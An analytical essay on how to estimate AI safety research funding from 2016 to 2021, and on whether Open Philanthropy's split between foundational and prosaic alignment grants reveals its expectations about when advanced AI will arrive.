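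Double counting always inflates the total, but it changes the foundational share only if the repeated money was split between foundational and prosaic work in different proportions from the rest. In Farquhar's figures for 2016, MIRI accounts for 38 percent of technical spending, all of it counted here as foundational. Adding the Future of Life Institute's grants as a separate line would count $1.22 million of university research twice and lower MIRI's share to 30 percent.

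Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund create a similar overlap, so McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* subtracts them from Open Philanthropy's total. In a hypothetical example, if Open Philanthropy gives $20 million, including $2 million to the fund, and the fund gives $5 million, the corrected total is $23 million instead of $25 million. If the fund holds some of the $2 million until the next year, the correction also moves that money to the year when the fund awards it.

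McAleese notes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave significant sums to the Long-Term Future Fund too, but he describes no matching correction. It gave about $2.1 million in 2021, and roughly two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that year were for AI, so about $1.4 million may still be double counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund itself started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which had received its money from Jaan Tallinn. A dollar of Tallinn's could therefore pass through BERI and both funds before reaching a researcher, and appear in four lists of donations.

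Estimators should subtract only money that was in their total and that an intermediary passed on. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists general support grants for each year from 2017 to 2020, totaling $626,000. The institute could have spent this money on its own staff instead of passing it on. Open Philanthropy also filed the grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so a total based only on its AI focus area would not include them.

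Counting money when the recipient gets it avoids most of these problems, because MIRI receives each dollar once, but it doesn't always show the original donor. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of lifetime donations, has separate lines for the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($3.37 million), Tallinn ($1.63 million) and BERI ($1.10 million). Much of this $6.1 million probably came from Tallinn. The list also includes $412,252 from the Future of Life Institute, so adding MIRI's budget to the institute's awards would count that sum twice.

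MIRI's donor list can't be used unadjusted for the years before 2022. It runs to April 2026 and probably includes the $1.6 million in matching funds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser. MIRI also credits donors with the matching funds their gifts attracted, so the same dollar may be listed twice. The list includes only donors who wish to be recognized, so the anonymous donor who gave MIRI $15.6 million in 2021 is missing.

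Even a single award can be reported at two amounts. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, while MIRI (2020) announced $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy. The $1.46 million difference is what Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to contribute through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The partnership did not go ahead, and other funders supplied the money. Merging the two sources without checking could produce a total of $13.9 million for this one award, and adding a separate line for Delo would count his planned share again.

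### Grants paid through MIRI and BERI

The Long-Term Future Fund decides who receives its grants, whereas MIRI sometimes only held money that a donor had already assigned to another group. For example, Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 through MIRI, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* lists another $50,000 given the same way. A coder who classifies grants by the name on the payment would count all of this money as foundational research.

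MIRI kept the $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave it to retrain programmers, which it expected to take three to six months per person. Some of the programmers may have gone on to do foundational research, and others may have joined a machine learning team. The grant is best left out of both sides of the split, like other training money.

These three grants total $300,000, or about 2 percent of what Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI for general support between 2016 and 2021, but they can matter much more in a single year. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI no general support in 2018, so the $250,000 it awarded that year for AI Impacts and retraining would make up all of MIRI's apparent foundational funding.

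BERI held larger sums for university groups. Open Philanthropy gave it $705,000 for work with CHAI, to employ machine learning researchers for one year and support the centre for two. That is more than three times the $200,000 that Good Ventures lists as a direct supplement for CHAI. BERI also received $450,000 for visiting researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*. A single label for BERI would misclassify one of these grants. The coder should label each grant by its purpose and by the group that used the money, then subtract that money from BERI's own spending.

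### Spreading awards over several years

Open Philanthropy often committed money for several years at once. An annualized total includes one year's portion of each award then running:

**annualized total for a year = sum of (award / duration) for every award running that year**

MIRI's awards show why this matters. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant that ended up at $2.65 million, or $1.33 million a year. The 2020 award of $7.7 million, which MIRI says was also for two years, adds $3.85 million a year. The awards overlap because MIRI grew faster than anyone had planned. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. That estimate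 implied $7.5 million over the three years, but MIRI spent about $17 million.

CHAI's awards overlap too. Open Philanthropy made the first five-year grant in August 2016, and Good Ventures dates the renewal to January 2021, about seven months before the first grant was due to end.

The next table compares the two methods using the amounts of the Open Philanthropy technical awards listed earlier. As in the earlier estimate of 32 percent, a tenth of CHAI's money counts as foundational and a tenth of OpenAI's as prosaic alignment. In the annualized columns, an award from the first half of a year starts that January, and an award from the second half starts the following January. Redwood's grant and two smaller ones from 2021 have no known duration, so they count in full that year. MIRI's 2016 grant also has no known duration and is left out.

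| Year | Award-year total | Foundational share | Annualized total | Foundational share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9.2 million | 41% | $2.1 million | 5% |
| 2018 | none listed | none | $4.0 million | 34% |
| 2019 | $2.9 million | 94% | $5.3 million | 51% |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | 100% | $8.2 million | 79% |
| 2021 | $24.0 million | 5% | $19.1 million | 22% |
| All five years | $43.7 million | 35% | $38.7 million | 39% |

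The two methods nearly agree over five years but give very different shares for single years. Open Philanthropy made no award to MIRI in 2021, although MIRI still had half of its 2020 award to use. The award-year share of 5 percent for 2021 therefore comes entirely from the small part of CHAI's grant that counts as foundational. Because the drop from 100 to 5 percent depends on the dates of a few grants, it is not good evidence of a sudden change of mind about foundational research.

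The highest shares also depend on awards missing from the list. The only award listed for 2020 went to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* shows about $2.3 million over five years for ten doctoral students. Counting all of that as prosaic lowers the 2020 award-year share from 100 to 77 percent, but the annualized share only from 79 to 75 percent. If the $705,000 grant to BERI for CHAI dates from 2019, including it would lower that year's award-year share from 94 to 77 percent.

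Annualized shares depend on which years each grant is assumed to cover. The foundational share for 2017 is 5 percent when MIRI's October award is counted from January 2018, which matches the years MIRI had in mind when it estimated its needs. Counting the award from 2017 raises the share to 40 percent. MIRI's 2016 grant could also have paid for work in 2017. Including it there, split evenly between foundational and prosaic research, would raise the 5 percent to 14 percent.

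The 2021 result depends on how long Redwood's grant was meant to last and how CHAI is labeled. If Redwood's grant and the two smaller grants covered two years each, the annualized foundational share is 30 percent instead of 22. If half of CHAI's money counts as foundational, the share is 25 percent by award year and 30 percent annualized, even with Redwood's grant counted in full, so the two methods give similar results.

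Equal instalments may not match the actual payments. Dividing the grants this way assigns $6.4 million of Open Philanthropy's money to MIRI's 2020 budget, or 86 percent of what MIRI spent that year. MIRI instead added the $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant to the new award and estimated $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, about 60 percent of its predicted budgets. It left out the last year of the 2017 award, probably because Open Philanthropy had already paid it. The $1.06 million is less than half of the 2019 grant, perhaps because Open Philanthropy immediately paid the money it added in November 2019.

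Large awards also make trends hard to measure. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an inflation-adjusted analysis of 107 grants, fits a straight line to the annual amounts from 2015 to 2021 and finds growth of $9.34 million a year. The correlation between year and amount is 0.65, so the line accounts for only about 42 percent of the variation. With seven annual totals, that correlation is not significant at the 5 percent level. Spreading each grant over its term would smooth the series but add no information, because the same few decisions would still determine most of the totals.

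Open Philanthropy published many of its late-2021 grants months after making them, and it delayed publishing at least one until it could make the second of two payments. An estimate made in early 2022 would therefore have missed some grants, whatever its method.

### The 2021 gifts and other unspent money

Much of the money MIRI received in 2021 was for later years. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the larger of its two cryptocurrency gifts, tokens from an anonymous investor that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compares the arrangement to a multi-year grant, and an estimator should treat it as one.

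Buterin's gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, had no such limit. MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2021. Half of Open Philanthropy's 2020 award and the first instalment of the anonymous gift covered about $6.4 million of that. MIRI therefore needed at most $1.1 million of Buterin's money that year, and possibly none, since it had other donors and savings.

Adding both gifts to Open Philanthropy's awards raises the foundational share for 2021 from 5 to 48 percent by award year. On an annualized basis, the share rises from 22 percent to between 31 and 43 percent, depending on how much of Buterin's gift belongs in 2021. These figures count the gifts as wholly foundational, which is doubtful because MIRI had announced five months earlier that its largest research programme had mostly failed, and the published terms of the anonymous gift limited when MIRI could spend it but did not specify a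 research agenda. Any money that MIRI still held at the end of 2021 had not yet funded either kind of research.

MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2021, slightly more than the $28.3 million it had spent since the start of 2016. It planned to spend about $6 million in 2022, so it had enough for roughly five years. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls its December 2025 campaign its first fundraiser in six years. An estimate of research before 2022 that included all the money given to MIRI by then would count several years of work that had not happened yet.

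Reserves are also a useful check on the records of donations:

**reserves at the end = reserves at the start + money received − money spent**

By this rule, MIRI's spending from 2016 to 2021 and its final reserves total $58.3 million. Open Philanthropy's general support and the two cryptocurrency gifts supplied $34.6 million. The other $23.7 million must have come from smaller donors, investment gains, pledges and MIRI's savings from before 2016. The calculation is rough because the figure for MIRI's reserves is rounded, but it suggests that counting only the largest gifts would miss a good deal of foundational money.

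CHAI also spent less than its annualized grants in 2021. Its three Open Philanthropy awards come to $3.6 million for that year, but the pandemic held its spending to $1.25 million. It ended the year with about $11 million in cash and pledges. This table compares MIRI and CHAI in 2021 under each measure. The award column includes the cryptocurrency gifts and CHAI's renewal. MIRI's annualized range depends on Buterin's gift.

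| Measure for 2021 | MIRI | CHAI | MIRI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards and gifts | $20.0 million | $12.0 million | 63% |
| Annualized awards and gifts | $6.4–10.7 million | $3.6 million | 64–75% |
| Spending | about $7.5 million | $1.25 million | 86% |

Counting only Open Philanthropy's awards would give MIRI a share of zero. The 86 percent figure is the best guide to where research money went that year, though some of MIRI's spending no longer went to foundational work. CHAI had the money but could not spend it as planned, so the figure does not show that donors preferred MIRI by six to one.

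The largest unspent gift of 2021, a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, went to the Future of Life Institute rather than to either group. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* mentions the donation but excludes it from its chart of funding. Adding it to the prosaic side for 2021 would cut the foundational share by award year from 48 percent to 3 percent. Nobody could have known in 2021 how much of the money, if any, would go to alignment research, so an estimate should count it only as the institute awards it to research groups.

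### How to correct an estimate

An estimator can deal with most of these errors by making the following choices before adding anything up.

1. Choose awards or spending, depending on whether the question is about donors' decisions or about the research itself. If the series uses awards, a group with no award in a given year gets a zero, even if its budget for that year is known.

2. Count each dollar at one point in the chain. For awards, the best point is usually the organization that chose the research group. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants then count as the fund's, and Open Philanthropy's payments to the fund drop out. A grant to AI Impacts through MIRI counts as Open Philanthropy's grant to AI Impacts. For spending, count the group that paid for the work and ignore the donors.

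3. Label the money by its purpose and by who used it. This takes strategy and training grants out of MIRI's total, and it puts BERI's work for CHAI on the same footing as CHAI's own research.

4. Spread each award over its stated duration, using the same rule for start dates throughout. If the duration is unknown, try one year and three years and see whether the share changes. Move an award to different years only if the donor or recipient has published a payment schedule or a limit on spending.

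5. Report the award-year and annualized shares together, with the dollar totals behind them and the reserves of the largest groups. For Open Philanthropy's listed awards in 2021, that means publishing both 5 percent and 22 percent, and noting that Redwood's grant is in the second figure in full.

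## What the shares can show about funders' horizon assumptions

Foundational research received perhaps a quarter to a third of Open Philanthropy's technical awards from 2016 to 2021. Someone could read that share as evidence of the funder's horizon assumption, which is its belief about how many years remain before advanced AI and so about when research must produce results. This reading assumes that donors who expected advanced AI soon would fund methods that fit existing systems, while donors who expected it late would fund theory.

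### The argument from timing

If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two, it will probably come from known methods, because there is little time to invent others. Research on aligning machine learning systems would then apply directly. A basic theory of agents might take decades to mature, and engineers would still have to turn it into working designs, so it would come too late. If advanced AI is fifty years off, researchers have time to build the theory, and current machine learning may be obsolete before anyone needs to align it. A donor who accepts this reasoning will move money towards prosaic work as the expected date gets closer, so an outsider can infer that date from how the donor splits the money.

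Christiano made a related argument in his 2016 essay, but he reasoned from timing to research priorities. He thought that if prosaic AI was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, because research has diminishing returns and fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes early.

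He concluded that prosaic alignment should probably be the field's largest focus, although he claimed only that prosaic AI was more than 10 percent likely. A donor who followed his advice could have put most of its money into prosaic work while thinking advanced AI was probably far off.

Advanced AI could also arrive late even if it comes from known methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor sees a 20 percent chance that advanced AI arrives early, and thinks it will come from known methods in 80 percent of the early cases and 20 percent of the late ones. The chance of prosaic AI is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent, and half of that comes from cases where AI arrives late.

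### Why Open Philanthropy funded MIRI

The best direct evidence about a funder's reasoning is Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2016 grant to MIRI. The five papers and results Open Philanthropy reviewed were all on "highly reliable agent design", the part of agent foundations that studies how an agent should reason and make decisions. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other with how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

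Open Philanthropy asked eight academics and four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) to review MIRI's research. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the foundation, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. With one exception, the reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

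The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. Open Philanthropy also reported a "strong consensus" that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). It defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

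This supports the argument from timing, because people who advised a major funder thought that foundational work would help least if AI came soon. But they were considering when AI would arrive together with how it would be built, so their judgment can't show how much timing alone mattered. It also doesn't include a probability for that scenario. Christiano, who published his argument for prosaic alignment the same year, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work, so preferring prosaic research did not mean dismissing foundational research.

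The foundation decided to give MIRI $500,000 a year rather than $1.5 million, though it thought any amount from zero to the full sum was defensible. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own evaluation, hoped MIRI would bring more people and a wider range of ideas into the field, and thought the research might improve now that some staff were turning to machine learning. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and to thank its staff for the time they had spent on the review. The last two reasons concern things MIRI had already done, so they are no evidence of when the foundation expected AI.

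In 2017 Dewey, who by then led the foundation's technical AI safety work, posted his own longer assessment and warned that colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff disagreed with parts of it. As he understood the case for MIRI's research, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. He gave a mature version of the research about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about 10 percent once he considered the other research people could do.

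The 20 percent partly reflected timing. Dewey thought AI built soon would be more likely to resemble existing machine learning, and he had found no case in which a complete theory of reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Much of his remaining hope for MIRI's approach rested on the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different. The drop from 20 to 10 percent came from his optimism about training systems to reason from human examples and feedback, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He thought success there would leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

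He also expected the foundation's technical grants to be valuable mostly because they would increase the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. He thought MIRI's research was less useful for that purpose because it had won few strong advocates among AI researchers. He still wanted to support some of it, and thought MIRI's size at the time was about right.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless more than doubled its annual support for MIRI that October. A machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction, one of the five results from the year before. In 2016 that result was unpublished, and only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed it. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".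 It had also made more grants in the field, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It gave no sign of having changed its view of when AI would arrive.

From 2019 a committee decided how much Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members were staff and trusted outside advisors, who read material from several large grantees in the effective altruism community and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals.

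Suppose five committee members have $10 million to divide. Four propose giving MIRI $1 million and the fifth proposes $5 million. Averaging their proposals gives MIRI $1.8 million, an amount nobody proposed, and each member may have assumed a different horizon. The committee was also comparing MIRI with other effective altruism groups, whatever they worked on, so its votes were not a choice between foundational and prosaic research.

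Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and it repeated this about the 2020 award, which was almost three times as large. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's fast-growing budget, so the award could have grown this much without any change in Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research or its expectations about AI.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

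The foundation also published its expectations directly. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would find at least a 1 percent chance.

Karnofsky put limited weight on surveys of AI researchers because he thought the answers were mostly off-the-cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who had listed the kinds of reasoning that AI systems could not yet do and looked for research that might close the gaps. He thought deep learning plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance might be enough. An AI that needed those breakthroughs would not be prosaic in Christiano's sense, even if it arrived within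 20 years.

In a second essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky added that transformative AI was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away". He had once thought that technical work done so far in advance would be irrelevant, since AI methods would have changed by the time the work was needed. He changed his mind partly because AI might come within 20 years, and partly because he had come to believe that a substantial amount of work was worth doing however long AI took.

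Karnofsky wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, AI would still be one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas but would get lower priority. This suggests that the horizon affected how much the foundation did about AI more than how it divided money between research agendas. Open Philanthropy still listed the 2016 forecast among its main writings on timelines after Karnofsky left in 2024, and it restated the forecast as a chance of at least 10 percent by 2036.

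In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation, made a much more detailed forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of the time, guided by biological quantities such as the size of the human brain. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, allowing for the requirement to fall as methods improved. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, she spread most of her probability over several biological comparisons and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Her median date was about 2050.

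The foundation had asked for Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), as the Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* points out, but had not adopted its conclusions. Cotra told readers of the report that its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". It was still a draft when she discussed it on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

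Cotra's forecast shows that a funder could expect prosaic methods to produce transformative AI without expecting it soon. She based the forecast on the cost of training systems by machine learning, and still expected transformative AI to take about thirty years. A donor who agreed with her would have had good reason to fund prosaic research, and also enough time to wait for foundational research to produce results.

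Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson produced estimates both later and earlier than hers. People who knew the work recalled it in 2025, in replies to Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One remembered his report on "semi-informative priors", which the foundation released in March 2021, as giving significantly later dates. By December 2021, Davidson also had a spreadsheet model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. It gave significantly earlier dates, and the foundation published it in January 2023.

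The grants don't follow these forecasts. Even with each award spread over its term, the foundational share fell from 79 percent in 2020 to 22 percent in 2021, and nothing the foundation published at the time suggests it had come to expect AI much sooner.

### From a share back to a date

Even if a funder chose its split deliberately, an outsider would have trouble working out its horizon. Suppose research has logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the money for an agenda adds the same amount of value. A funder with a budget *B* gives *x* to foundational work and the rest to prosaic work, to maximize

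***wF* ln(*x*) + *wP* ln(*B* − *x*).**

The weights *wF* and *wP* reflect how valuable the funder thinks each kind of research is. At the best split, another dollar does equal good on either side, so *wF*/*x* = *wP*/(*B* − *x*). Solving for the foundational share gives

***x*/*B* = *wF* / (*wF* + *wP*).**

Each weight is an average over early and late arrival. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives early, then *wF* is *p* times the value of foundational work in that case plus (1 − *p*) times its value if AI arrives late. *wP* is calculated the same way for prosaic work.

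The argument from timing is strongest if foundational work is worth nothing when AI arrives early. Let *p* be the probability that AI arrives early, and let prosaic work be worth 1 whenever AI arrives and foundational work be worth *v* if AI arrives late. The foundational share is then (1 − *p*)*v* / (1 + (1 − *p*)*v*). The table gives this share for several values of *p* and *v*.

| Value of late foundational work (*v*) | 10% chance of early arrival | 50% chance | 90% chance |
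|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 20% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 33% | 9% |

Two funders with very different assumptions both give 20 percent to foundational research. One sees a 50 percent chance of early arrival and values late foundational work half as much as prosaic work. The other sees only a 10 percent chance of early arrival but values late foundational work about 0.28 times as much as prosaic work. An outsider who sees only their grants can't tell which funder holds which assumptions.

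Under these assumptions, the share sets an upper limit on *p*. If foundational work is never worth more than prosaic work, a funder that gives it a quarter of the money can't put the chance of early arrival above 67 percent, and one that gives it a third can't put it above 50 percent. But the limit disappears if foundational work has some value when AI comes early. If it is worth a third as much as prosaic work in both cases, the funder gives it a quarter of the money whatever *p* is.

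The model also can't produce a foundational share above 50 percent, even for a funder that is certain AI will arrive late and values both kinds of work equally. Open Philanthropy's share was 79 percent in 2020, so its beliefs about when AI will arrive can't alone explain it.

Christiano's guess about urgency makes the inference even weaker. If research matters ten times as much when AI arrives early, prosaic work is worth 10 in that case and 1 otherwise. A funder with a 10 percent chance of early arrival and a *v* of 0.5 then has a *wP* of 1.9 and a *wF* of 0.45, and gives 19 percent to foundational work. Someone who ignored urgency would infer from that 19 percent that the funder thought early arrival was about as likely as not, when the funder had put the chance at 10 percent.

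The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, doubling the money for an agenda halves the value of the next dollar, and the funder with even odds and a *v* of 0.5 gives foundational work 20 percent. That share would rise to 33 percent if doubling cut the value of the next dollar to a quarter, and fall to 6 percent if doubling cut it by only about 30 percent. Nobody knows which of these curves best describes alignment research.

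### Other reasons for the split

Open Philanthropy had few groups to choose from at first. In 2016, Karnofsky was not sure he would find any very large funding opportunities that year, and he considered senior staff time scarcer than money. MIRI already existed, worked full time on the problem and could use more money. Dewey noted that other technical AI safety work usually also took a good deal of staff time. These conditions would have favoured MIRI early on. When Redwood and other prosaic groups later appeared, the foundational share could fall without anyone revising a forecast.

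Limits on how much of a group's budget one donor will pay had the opposite effect, making the foundational share lower than the funder wanted. For example, a funder might have $20 million for technical research and want to spend $8 million of it, or 40 percent, on foundational work. The only foundational group it trusts has a budget of $6 million, and the funder will pay no more than half, so it gives the group $3 million. If it spends everything else on prosaic research, the foundational share is 15 percent. If it saves the $5 million it could not place, the share is 20 percent.

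A funder's doubts about the quality of foundational research can also look like a short horizon. In the model, a funder that sees a 50 percent chance of early arrival and sets *v* at 0.5 gives 20 percent to foundational research. If disappointing papers lead it to halve its estimate of the work's value, the share drops to 11 percent. The funder's forecast hasn't changed, but an outsider who assumed that *v* was still 0.5 would infer that the funder now saw a 75 percent chance of early arrival. The 2017 grant shows the same effect in reverse, since one favourable review helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support.

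Some of the money for MIRI was a form of diversification. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's reasoning highly unusual and thought it useful to have some people look for ways in which standard approaches could fail. Dewey wanted to fund enough of the research to learn whether it was more important than it seemed. That goal calls for a certain amount of money, so the share for foundational work falls as the total budget grows, even if the funder's expectations stay the same. If $3 million a year is enough, foundational work gets 30 percent of a $10 million budget and 10 percent of a $30 million one.

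A donor may also favour foundational work because others are less likely to pay for it. Larks argued that such work was harder to replace, and Dewey thought other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect it. Suppose prosaic work is worth 1 and foundational work 0.2, and the model therefore gives foundational work 17 percent. If others would fund 60 percent of the prosaic work anyway but only 10 percent of the foundational work, the funder's money adds 0.4 through prosaic work and 0.18 through foundational work, and the best foundational share rises to 31 percent.

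Views on timing probably had some influence on several of these judgments. A reviewer who expects neural networks to lead to advanced AI soon will find a theory of idealized agents less relevant, and may describe that as a doubt about the research. Open Philanthropy's advisors explicitly made this connection. But the grants reflect their views on timing together with everything else the foundation considered.

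### Foundational work on a short horizon

MIRI's leaders are the clearest counterexample to the idea that foundational research implies a long horizon. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that smarter-than-human AI might be decades away, but they thought it prudent to start early on the problems in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* because those problems looked hard. That reason applies whether AI is near or far.

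As Dewey understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky thought a catastrophe was very likely without significant progress on many of these problems, and that other kinds of research were very unlikely to make up for the lack of progress. Soares replied with an example. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That seemingly small decision was still causing security flaws decades later. He expected that, late in a project, developers would find it particularly hard to improvise an understanding of how an AI system directs its own reasoning. If he was right, the early arrival of advanced AI would make foundational work more urgent.

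In the model, someone with this view might value foundational work at 1 and prosaic work at 0.1, no matter when AI arrives. So they would give 91 percent of their funding to foundational research regardless of *p*.

The disagreement with Christiano was largely about how hard the problem was. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expected AI that resembled current systems to be easier to align than MIRI thought. One of his reasons was that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible, so he thought AI safety problems were reasonably likely to be easy. Two donors who agreed on when advanced AI would arrive could still fund different kinds of research because they disagreed about how hard it would be to align.

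Concern about how soon AGI might arrive was a factor when MIRI scaled back its main research programme in 2020, but it did not persuade MIRI's leaders to favour prosaic work. An outsider who inferred their timelines from their budget would have wrongly concluded that they expected AGI to arrive late.

### Disagreement about the record in 2025

In December 2025 Yudkowsky claimed that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Open Philanthropy and people close to it had relied on mistaken forecasts that controlled funding. He cited Cotra's median of about thirty years and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that these reports represented the foundation's thinking and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views. He invited people with better information to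 correct him.

Yudkowsky's complaint contradicts the argument from timing. If funders with long horizons prefer foundational research, a median of thirty years should have helped MIRI, but he thought it had hurt. His account makes sense if a long horizon and a low estimate of the risk made the whole problem seem less urgent, which would reduce funding for every agenda.

A researcher who had worked at CHAI when the foundation was funding it replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. The researcher agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly summarized the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research. The researcher argued that people nearly always prefer to act on the possibility that AI comes soon, because they have more influence over what happens in that case. Christiano had given a similar reason for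 urgency in 2016. If the foundation reasoned this way, its grants reflected the early cases it most wanted to prepare for much more than its median forecast.

The same researcher once asked someone at Open Philanthropy about a belief and got no answer, because the foundation didn't want its grantees to fit their work to its opinions. Another participant remembered a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with the foundation on AI or advised it. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but would not do so in public, because they feared drawing in people who would see AI's importance but not its risks. These are personal memories from years later, and one is deliberately anonymous. If the second is accurate, some of the foundation's advisors may have expected AI earlier than its published forecasts suggest.
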